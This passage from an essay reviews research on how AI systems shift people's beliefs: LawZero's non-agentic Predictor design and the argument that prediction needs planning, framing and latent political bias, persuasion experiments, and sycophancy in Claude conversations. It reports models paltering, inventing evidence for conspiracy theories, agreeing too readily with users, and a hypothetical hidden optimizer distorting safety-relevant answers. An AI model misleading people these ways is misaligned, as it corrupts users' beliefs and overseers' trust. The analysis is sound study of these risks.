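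That update had also been trained on ratings, so we can't tell from it what selection does alone. It is still a conjecture that selection has made commercial systems steadily more influential over many releases. Selection can also make systems less influential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

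Selection would also be a problem for a system like LawZero's. LawZero's rule of consequence invariance covers the choice between saved versions as well as training, but Bengio and colleagues state the formal requirement in terms of explicit algorithmic signals. Suppose hospitals cancelled their subscriptions to a Predictor that gave discouraging answers, and its maker went back to an earlier version that gave more encouraging ones. The company would have selected a Predictor for its effect on customers, even though no algorithm had broken the rule. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover managers' decisions as well as software.

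### Does good prediction need planning?

Companies could in principle avoid both ratings and popularity contests. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that steering would come back anyway, because excellent prediction requires it. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires discovering new laws, which means designing and running experiments. If someone is halfway through building the apparatus and finds that it needs stronger magnets, they have to change the plan. Even deciding what to think about, and in what order, takes strategy. They conclude that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

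Yudkowsky and Soares use "steering" here broadly, to include directing one's own thoughts. A weather model that spends extra computing time on an approaching storm steers in this sense, even though it doesn't choose its forecast to influence what people do after reading it. Their argument undermines the case for a non-agentic predictor only if planning its thoughts leads the predictor to plan its effects on the world. They give reasons to expect planning in any strong predictor, but their real disagreement with LawZero is about this further step.

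On LawZero's side, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system can design good experiments from probabilities alone, without human-like agency. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment X would give a positive result with probability 0.9 under one theory and 0.1 under the other, while for experiment Y the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. By the standard measure of information, X is expected to resolve about 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty between the theories, and Y about 0.03. A predictor can supply the four probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code can then choose X.

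The code that makes this choice does steer. Bengio and colleagues answer the argument about planning by putting all such steering in the Scaffold, whose code people can read. This steering includes searching databases, running simulations and making plans. The Predictor may use a tool's results only as information for the question at hand. If engineers train a component to choose which tools to use, they should define success as better predictions, not effects in the world.

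I think this deals well with experiments, since people can write down a rule for choosing them, but less well with the choice of thoughts. LawZero's Explainer, which proposes hypotheses for the Predictor to weigh, is a trained network, so nobody can simply read how it picks them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden optimizer in the Predictor's weights could in principle give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Their defence is the safety theorem, which depends on the unproven assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare. They also say that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design removes.

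Even a Predictor that never steers can be part of a system that does. *AI Safety* describes a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Suppose a drug company gives its scaffold the goal of selling more of its drug. The scaffold drafts a hundred letters to a hospital's buyer and asks the Predictor how likely she is to place an order after reading each one. The Predictor estimates 20 per cent for a plain summary of the trials and 35 per cent for a letter that opens with a dying patient, so the scaffold sends the letter about the patient.

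The Predictor may give both estimates honestly, and it gains nothing from the sale. An auditor could find the goal in the scaffold's code, but the buyer sees only the letter. The guardrail would block the letter only if sending it made some harm on the designers' list sufficiently more likely. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agent, and their proof does not cover the safety of such agents.

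## How plain information moves opinions

The drug company's scaffold sent the letter about the dying patient because of its likely effect on the buyer. Even if every sentence is true, a page about the drug from an AI with no stake in the sale can also change the buyer's opinion through what it includes, leaves out, puts first and names.

### Two accurate summaries of one strike

Suppose an employer cuts the pay of 2,000 dockworkers and they stop work for six days. Their union turns down an offer of arbitration and opens a kitchen for the strikers' families. Nobody gets hurt, the city's hospital runs short of supplies, and the pay cut stays in force. One summary might read:

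> After their employer cut their pay, 2,000 dockworkers walked out. For six days their union fed the strikers' families from its own kitchen, and nobody got hurt.

Another might read:

> A six-day shutdown of the port left the city's hospital short of supplies. The dockworkers' union had turned down arbitration, and its 2,000 members went back to work with nothing gained.

Both summaries are factually accurate. The first gives the workers' reason for striking and omits the hospital. The second opens with the hospital and omits the pay cut, so a reader can't tell why the workers went on strike. "Walked out" describes something the workers did, while "shutdown" describes something that happened to the city. A longer summary could include every fact, but the writer would still have to put one of them first and choose between "walkout" and "shutdown". Such choices are usually called framing.

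*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives a real example. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law prohibiting abortion once doctors can detect cardiac activity in an embryo. Wikipedia reports the signing in a neutral tone. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, begins its version with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier for political text put the chance that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. These figures measure how easily software can tell the sentences apart, not how far either one would move a reader.

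### Four versions of the same history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on readers. Its 1,912 participants matched the US population on several demographic characteristics. Each participant read about both the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the 1968 student protests by the Third World Liberation Front, which wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour.

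Each participant read one randomly assigned version. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read default summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two versions, the researchers gave GPT-4o liberal or conservative opinions from survey data and had it write from that point of view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column of the table shows the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary.

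| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers in a liberal direction, although nobody had asked for that. This is latent bias, a slant in a model's ordinary output. The effect was about half as large as the effect of deliberate liberal framing and about as large as the effect of deliberate conservative framing.

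A difference of 0.10 is small, the same as if one reader in ten moved by a full point and the rest didn't move. Shu and colleagues describe it as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This makes it sound larger than it is, because 3.47 and 3.57 fall on either side of the midpoint between those two labels.

The estimate is also imprecise. If the researchers divided participants equally among the four versions, about 480 people read each one, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the default effect runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27 standard deviations. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default summaries when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. Yet if the default summaries moved the whole sample by 0.10, they must have moved at least one group by at least that much.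 Either the groups were too small for the effect to reach significance, or chance contributed to the overall result.

Comparing the two deliberate framings gives stronger evidence that framing matters. GPT-4o wrote both, so differences in style between Wikipedia and an AI cannot explain the 0.31-point gap between their readers. The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts. The conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives, possibly because the instruction conflicted with the model's own leaning and made the text less convincing.

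The experiment covered two events and one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to give many similar events a liberal framing, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even when it was not told to write as a historian. They did not test how those other summaries affected readers. Other models may lean the same way. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots, reports that most larger models lean slightly left on average. A press release about the experiment, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, calls the effects modest but suggests that they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test repeated use.

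### Answers that lean towards the person asking

Everyone who read a given version in that experiment read the same text, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations can give each person a different one. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit carried out just before the 2026 midterm elections. In it, 160 ChatGPT users in five US states asked the same questions about the election in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no indication of which answers were personalized.

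Repeating the questions was necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance. A personalized answer differed from an unpersonalized one by 0.12 standard deviations more than two unpersonalized answers differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers also found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources ChatGPT used, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize. A user would be unlikely to notice it in a single answer.

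These results are preliminary, and they describe the chatbots' answers, not any change in users' opinions. They also don't establish the cause. Training on approval might teach a chatbot to emphasize what a user likes to hear, but a model that only imitates text might do the same, since people who write like Democrats often get replies written for Democrats. GPT-4o's history summaries moved readers in the same direction on average, whereas personalized emphasis would push Democrats and Republicans apart, so small shifts would add up differently across a population.

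### Facts from an AI that isn't trying to persuade

*Just the Facts* (2026) tests whether removing an AI's aim of persuading also removes most of the persuasion, using conversations between people and an AI about conspiracy theories. In the baseline condition, the AI tried to talk people out of the theory. In another, its instructions did not explicitly tell it to persuade, but it could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments.

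Without that aim, the AI still reduced belief by an average of 11.62 points. The estimated difference from the baseline was about half a point, and the data were about nine times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The true difference could still plausibly be as large as four or five points in either direction. Telling people openly that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments clearly did worse.

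In this experiment, most of the influence came from the facts and arguments, and it persisted when the researchers removed the instruction to persuade. The subject made this easier because the evidence on most conspiracy theories favours one side, so an accurate account will move people toward that side whoever gives it. An honest account of immigration policy would include facts that favour each side, and it might move people much less. The AI could also argue against the theory more directly than an encyclopedia article would.

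*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes a 2025 finding that people see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and so are less resistant to views they disagree with. If this is right, an AI with a deserved reputation for having no goals could have more influence than a known advocate, even when its facts are wrong or incomplete.

### How deliberate persuasion compares

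Experiments with AI that does try to persuade give a rough idea of how far a conversation can move opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with human persuaders. In its main studies, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it. Across the first two studies, the AI raised agreement by 13.9 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. On the same measure, elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and ordinary people recruited online raised it by 4.7.

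On the five-point scale that Shu and colleagues used, a shift of 0.10 is 2.5 per cent of the range, so the latent bias moved readers a little less than a fifth as far as the AI persuaders did. This comparison is rough, because the persuaders' effect is measured against a conversation with no information on the subject, and the latent bias against another informative text. The persuaders also used conversation, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with an AI persuaded people more than reading a 200-word message from one.

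Information seems to account for much of the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

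But more claims may not always mean more influence. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told to be concise used about half as many words and a third fewer claims, and was not detectably less persuasive. The limits Hackenburg and colleagues imposed also slowed the AI down, so the number of claims was not the only thing that changed. It is therefore uncertain how much influence a system that only answers questions would lose by giving shorter answers.

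The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The first figure is lower than 13.9 because it covers only the conversations they could follow up. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. Someone who asks a chatbot about politics every week might be persuaded again before the previous effect faded, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

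In election experiments, opinions move less when people already have a candidate. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US election. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points.

### Why survey experiments may overstate the danger

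Even these smaller effects come from people who agreed to take part and were paid to read the messages. Outside a study, a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign would struggle to get people to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. They also note that messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

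Better persuasion doesn't help a campaign much if hardly anyone listens. If an AI persuader moves people by 13.9 points, but only one in a hundred people invited by a campaign agrees to talk, the average effect across everyone invited is 0.14 points. The gain over what campaigns already do is also uncertain. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. An earlier experiment, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), compared chatbots with a video of a human advocate on immigration. Both persuaded people, with no detectable difference between their effects immediately or five weeks later.

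Participants may also be more receptive in a study than they would be elsewhere. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, an article on the immigration experiment, points out that people knew they were talking to an AI as part of scientific research, which may have made the AI seem more neutral.

These objections apply less to plain information, because people go looking for it. A student who asks a chatbot about the Seattle General Strike has chosen to read the answer and has no reason to guard against persuasion. If the default summary moves everyone who asks by 2.5 per cent of the scale, its average effect among them is about 18 times that of the campaign whose invitations most people ignore. But the student may skim the answer, and most of her questions to chatbots will have nothing to do with politics. An experiment that shows people two summaries and asks for their opinions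 straight afterwards can't establish how often such shifts happen in ordinary use or how long they last.

### What a rule of accuracy removes

An AI that only informs people should at least tell them the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that requirement protects people. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against it.

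The table shows the first three of the four experiments. The last column gives the share of the AI's claims for its side that were false.

| AI and its instructions | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
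| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Without the requirement, the AI raised belief about as easily as it lowered it, even though fact-checking classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI's arguments more highly when it argued for the theory than against it. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that in conversations about policy, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt it had made things up. People who cannot spot an AI's falsehoods have to rely on its developers to prevent them.

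The accuracy requirement cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against the theories almost unchanged. Part of that reduction came from conversations in which the AI was told to argue for the theory but didn't. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases, and the AI often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

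In the rest, the AI kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points, while making few false claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a speaker might describe a secret government experiment from decades ago accurately enough to pass a fact-check, but leave out that nothing connects it to the theory under discussion.

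A system that doesn't steer will not deliberately use true statements to mislead readers, but its latent bias can make it leave out the same facts a deliberate deceiver would and give readers the same false impression.

Omissions are also harder to correct than false claims. In the first experiment, after the AI had argued for a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one, and belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. An accurate but incomplete answer has no false claim to rebut, so somebody has to know what is missing to correct it.

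Developers can build models that do more than check each claim. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2's approach works well when the facts favour one conclusion. It would not help anyone choose between the two summaries of the dockworkers' strike, because both are accurate and the disagreement is about what matters.

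### Encyclopedias as a baseline

People have long taken information from sources that do not respond to them, such as Wikipedia. A Wikipedia article has no goals and stays the same whoever reads it and whatever they do afterwards, but the people who edit it may want to change minds. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* cites evidence that articles with more revisions show less bias, which suggests that editors correct one another's slants. An AI-written encyclopedia has a single author instead of many editors, and that author's leaning can affect every article. Grokipedia launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and has not reviewed edits from users since around April 2026. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its framing can reach people who have never visited it.

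Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia as their baseline, but their experiment cannot show that Wikipedia is neutral. They would have found the same difference of 0.10 points if GPT-4o's summaries were balanced and Wikipedia's leaned to the right. In *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia*, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger (2026) says that the site has abandoned neutrality and should call its policy "the establishment point of view". His evidence is a review, written entirely by Anthropic's chatbot Claude, of articles on ten topics. This is weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole, because ten topics are few and Claude may have a latent bias of its own. But he is right that Wikipedia's neutrality needs its own evidence.

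### Whether any answer can be neutral

Some people conclude that no answer is neutral. Any answer short enough to read leaves things out, so it needs a rule for what to keep. Keeping what matters most depends on someone's view of what matters, and keeping what most sources mention favours whoever wrote the most sources. Giving both sides equal space helps a side with little evidence, and giving space in proportion to the evidence requires judging the evidence. Refusing to answer sends the reader to another source or leaves her with the opinion she already had. If every option favours something, designers who promise a neutral AI are only hiding the slant they chose.

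This argument is right that no answer can be perfectly neutral, but some answers can still be more slanted than others. Similarly, every flat map of the Earth has some distortion, but some maps distort distances much less than others.

For a factual question, one can test a summary by comparing what people believe after reading it with what they would believe after studying all the evidence. Suppose buyers who read every trial of the drug put its chance of working at 50 per cent on average, while those who read one summary say 53 and those who read another say 65. Neither summary is perfectly neutral, but readers of the first are off by 3 points and readers of the second by 15. This test takes a lot of work, and it fails if the full record is incomplete, as when journals never published the failed trials.

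Questions about values have no agreed answer. Whether dockworkers should strike over a pay cut depends partly on how one weighs their wages against a hospital's need for supplies. But one can still check whether an AI treats similar cases alike. If it calls one politician "a longstanding pro-life advocate", it should describe her opponent's views on abortion just as prominently, and in words the opponent would use. One can also ask supporters and opponents of the strike whether a summary includes the facts they consider most important. A summary that both groups find tolerable is less slanted than one that only supporters would accept.

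Treating cases alike doesn't guarantee neutrality. An AI that opened every account of a strike with the damage to the public would treat all strikes the same way but disadvantage strikers every time. Comparing its accounts of different strikes would expose this only if somebody also asked why the damage should come first.

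## How joint writing, conversation and advice change people

Someone who reads a summary of the dockworkers' strike can then stop thinking about it. Suppose instead that a woman in the port city asks a chatbot to help her write to the local newspaper about the strike. She has to take a position and put it into words, some of which the chatbot proposes. She mentions that her brother works at the docks. Over the next week she comes back to ask whether he was wrong to strike and what she should say to him at dinner.

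Here the chatbot helps her write, talks with her and advises her, so it can influence her in ways that a page of facts can't. When she signs the letter, she makes its arguments publicly. If the chatbot's answers are slanted, the slant can influence her again each time she returns, and the chatbot can fit its answers to what she has told it. When she asks whether her brother was wrong, she leaves part of that judgement to the chatbot. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for cases where people leave it to an AI to form and uphold their beliefs, and the AI then affects how they act and what else they believe. People could offload beliefs even to a model that only continues text and has no interest in the strike.

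### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant changed the opinions these people expressed in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and in a survey afterwards.

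Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in Science Advances in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. While some typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group wrote without help.

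On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The fixed list contained the same arguments but had a weaker effect, so part of the assistant's influence must have come from how people encountered the arguments. The act of writing could explain the difference, but so could the fact that the suggestions arrived one at a time, just when the writer needed something to say, whereas participants could skim the list.

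In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not.

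The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Perhaps the warnings failed because people learned that a bias existed but not which of their own thoughts it had affected.

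The effect is roughly twice that of GPT-4o's deliberately liberal history summaries. Those summaries are the fairest comparison because Williams-Ceci's team also built in the bias on purpose, but the comparison is still rough because the topics and designs differed.

Ordinary writing assistants have slants too. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help to make about 2.5 million prompts. The models tested had very similar biases on the vast majority of issues. An assistant could therefore lean one way on fracking without being told to. The effect of such a default slant on the writer's views is still unknown, but it would probably be less than half a point if the suggestions were less one-sided.

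### Do people come to believe what they have written?

Williams-Ceci's team built on older psychology research, which found that changing what people write can change what they think. She mentions three possible explanations. People may feel uncomfortable after writing something they don't believe, and adjust their opinion to match (cognitive dissonance). They may work out what they think by looking at what they wrote, much as an outsider would (self-perception). Or writing one side of a case may make its arguments easier to recall when they answer the survey (biased scanning).

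All three explanations would account for the assistant doing better than the list. They differ in how well they explain another result of the first experiment. Roughly 30 per cent of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too, so accepting its sentences cannot be what changed their minds. Biased scanning explains this most easily, since it only requires people to have the arguments in mind. The other two could still apply if the suggestions changed what people typed themselves. For example, a writer might reject a phrase about tests giving every pupil the same chance and then write a paragraph about fairness.

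The people who accepted no suggestions also selected themselves. Someone who already favoured testing and had plenty to say might accept none, and it would look as if the assistant had changed her view. This is less of a worry in the second experiment, because the researchers knew people's views beforehand, and Scientific American reports that those who used none of the suggested text shifted their views across all the topics.

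Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find out which explanation is right. The answer would matter to people who build writing assistants. If people infer their opinions from their own essays, it might help to mark which sentences came from the AI. If their opinions shift because one side's arguments are fresh in their minds, it should help more if the assistant suggests arguments for both sides. The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so the shift may fade, or it may build up in someone who uses the same assistant every day.

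### What people ask of Claude

The writing experiments randomly assigned people to an assistant with a known bias. The largest body of evidence on ordinary conversation comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025.

They count an exchange as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, draws her into value judgements that are not really her own, or leads her to act against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might leave her wrongly believing that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, even though that isn't her own view. Or, if she is short of time and asks it to draft her public comment, the draft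 might misstate her position.

A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* for such harm. Another copy of Claude rated each one from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, a severe case is one where the AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. For value judgements and actions, it is one where the user systematically leaves moral questions, or many decisions in different parts of life, to the AI. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

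| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The cases are most common in conversations about personal topics. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. (The figure for relationships is about 9.5 per cent in Anthropic's summary.) The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all conversations.

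In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude most often agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, commonly about what was going on in someone else's mind, and rarely made things up. The user then built on that agreement and sought more of it, so most of these conversations escalated. Conversations about values and actions were steadier. Users asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative or exactly what message to send to a partner, and later returned with the next decision.

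Anthropic writes that an AI "steers" some users in such cases, but it uses the word for influence in general. According to Anthropic, users asked for these answers, Claude provided them, and the users mostly accepted them. Claude needs no plan to do this, since a model that had only learned to imitate helpful people would also write the message if asked.

Some users appeared to act on what they had been told. The researchers found signs of this in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent) for false beliefs and about 270 (0.018 per cent) for actions. In the second group, people had sent partners and relatives messages that Claude drafted, then expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These counts are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

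### What the ratings say

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average in all three categories. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but it was below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or taken on a value judgement that wasn't theirs. The lower approval is partly a result of how the researchers identified these cases, since regret was one of the signs they looked for.

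A company that trained directly on these ratings would therefore reward the wrong conversations. The researchers also tested a preference model, which is software that scores candidate replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had the model choose among as many as 32 replies to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. Unlike the users, who appeared to prefer such replies, the model neither favoured them nor selected against them.

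In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. People may have grown more comfortable telling a chatbot about their troubles. Or, as models made fewer simple mistakes, the sample may have included fewer complaints about them, which would raise the share of all other conversations.

### How far to trust the count

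Anthropic supplied the data for *Who's in Charge?*, and an Anthropic model graded conversations with the company's own chatbot. The company has a commercial interest in low numbers. But two of the four authors hold positions outside it, the finding about ratings is unflattering, and the team released its grading instructions so that others can use them on other chatbots. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, included the paper in its 2026 programme, but the paper contains no raw conversations that outsiders could check.

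The rare categories are also hard to count. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. If Claude wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, those mistakes would account for nearly two-thirds of the reported rate of 1 in 1,300. Other errors push the figures down. An initial filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the study looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who hands over one small decision every day. Sharma and colleagues say the rates are not precise estimates.

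A bigger gap is that nobody knows what these users would have believed without Claude. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may have been certain of it before he first talked to Claude.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tries to separate users' influence on chatbots from chatbots' influence on users, using chat logs from people with delusions. Of the users' messages, 15.3 per cent endorsed a delusion, compared with 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only users influence chatbots. The test statistic was 2,988, where chance alone would give about 3. But with more than 390,000 messages, even a weak influence produces a huge statistic. A third factor, such as a worsening illness, could also account for some of the pattern. And since everyone in the sample had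 delusions, the logs can't be used to estimate how often chatbots lead other people into them.

### The dials hypothesis

Users may give the same claim more weight when it comes from one chatbot than from another. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a preprint by Morrin and co-authors, treats a chatbot's answers as testimony, like the word of a friend. It proposes that settings such as whether the chatbot remembers the user, and how warm or deferential it is, are dials that change how reliable the testimony seems.

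A simple version of belief updating shows how this would work. Suppose a woman's conviction that her colleagues are plotting against her stands at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the chatbot talks as if it should be 80. She ends up at an average of the two, weighted by how reliable each seems:

new conviction = (w₁ × 20 + w₂ × 80) / (w₁ + w₂).

If she gives her own view four times the weight of the chatbot's, she moves to 32. If months of friendly, well-remembered conversation have led her to give the two views equal weight, the same sentence moves her to 50. Repetition has a similar effect. Three such replies at the original weight would move her to about 46 if she treated each as fresh evidence, even though the chatbot had learned nothing new between them.

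Morrin and co-authors describe a range of changes in what people believe, from slow, ordinary drift to the delusions that clinicians have begun to describe. They compare an AI's settings to drugs that change how the brain weighs social evidence. They suggest that clinicians might adjust these settings to help patients, and warn that others could use them to radicalize people or sell spiritual revelations.

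For now, this hypothesis rests on an argument and an analogy. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* gives one reason for caution. It found that personalized models challenged the user's assumptions more when they acted as advisers, but gave up their own positions much more often under pushback when they acted as social peers. So the effect of memory may depend on the chatbot's role. These results concern the models' behaviour, though, and the hypothesis is about people's beliefs. To test it, researchers would need to give people identical claims over several weeks, vary only the chatbot's memory or manner, and measure whose opinions changed.

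If the hypothesis is right, even a chatbot with no goals has traits, such as warmth, that someone has to set. A developer who makes the chatbot warmer because warmth makes people trust its answers is steering, whether or not the model is.

### Taking advice

People do take an AI's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to Sharma and colleagues, neither this randomized trial nor a similar one found a discernible long-term benefit to people's well-being.

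People over-rely on advice when they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment on how often people change their judgements when an AI disagrees with them. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers had described the AI as trained for the task. Over 300 rounds, participants switched 32.72 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed, so second thoughts alone explain almost none of the switching. Practice had already removed a small bias in the participants' own judgements, but working with the AI made them more biased again.

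Whether switching a third of the time is too much depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose people disagree with an AI 100 times on questions with two possible answers, and switch equally often whether or not it is right. If the AI is right in 80 of those cases, they correct about 26 mistakes and abandon about 7 correct answers. If it is right in only 40, they correct about 13 mistakes and abandon about 20 correct answers. Switching more often when the AI is right protects people, but to do that they need some way to tell when it is right.

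Reasons can help with this. *Tailored to you* describes work by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. The participants judging faces got only an answer, with no reasoning to inspect, and the hospital buyer is in much the same position when she reads "70 per cent". Designs that restrict an AI to bare probabilities have the drawback of giving the reader little to check.

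### When the reader holds office

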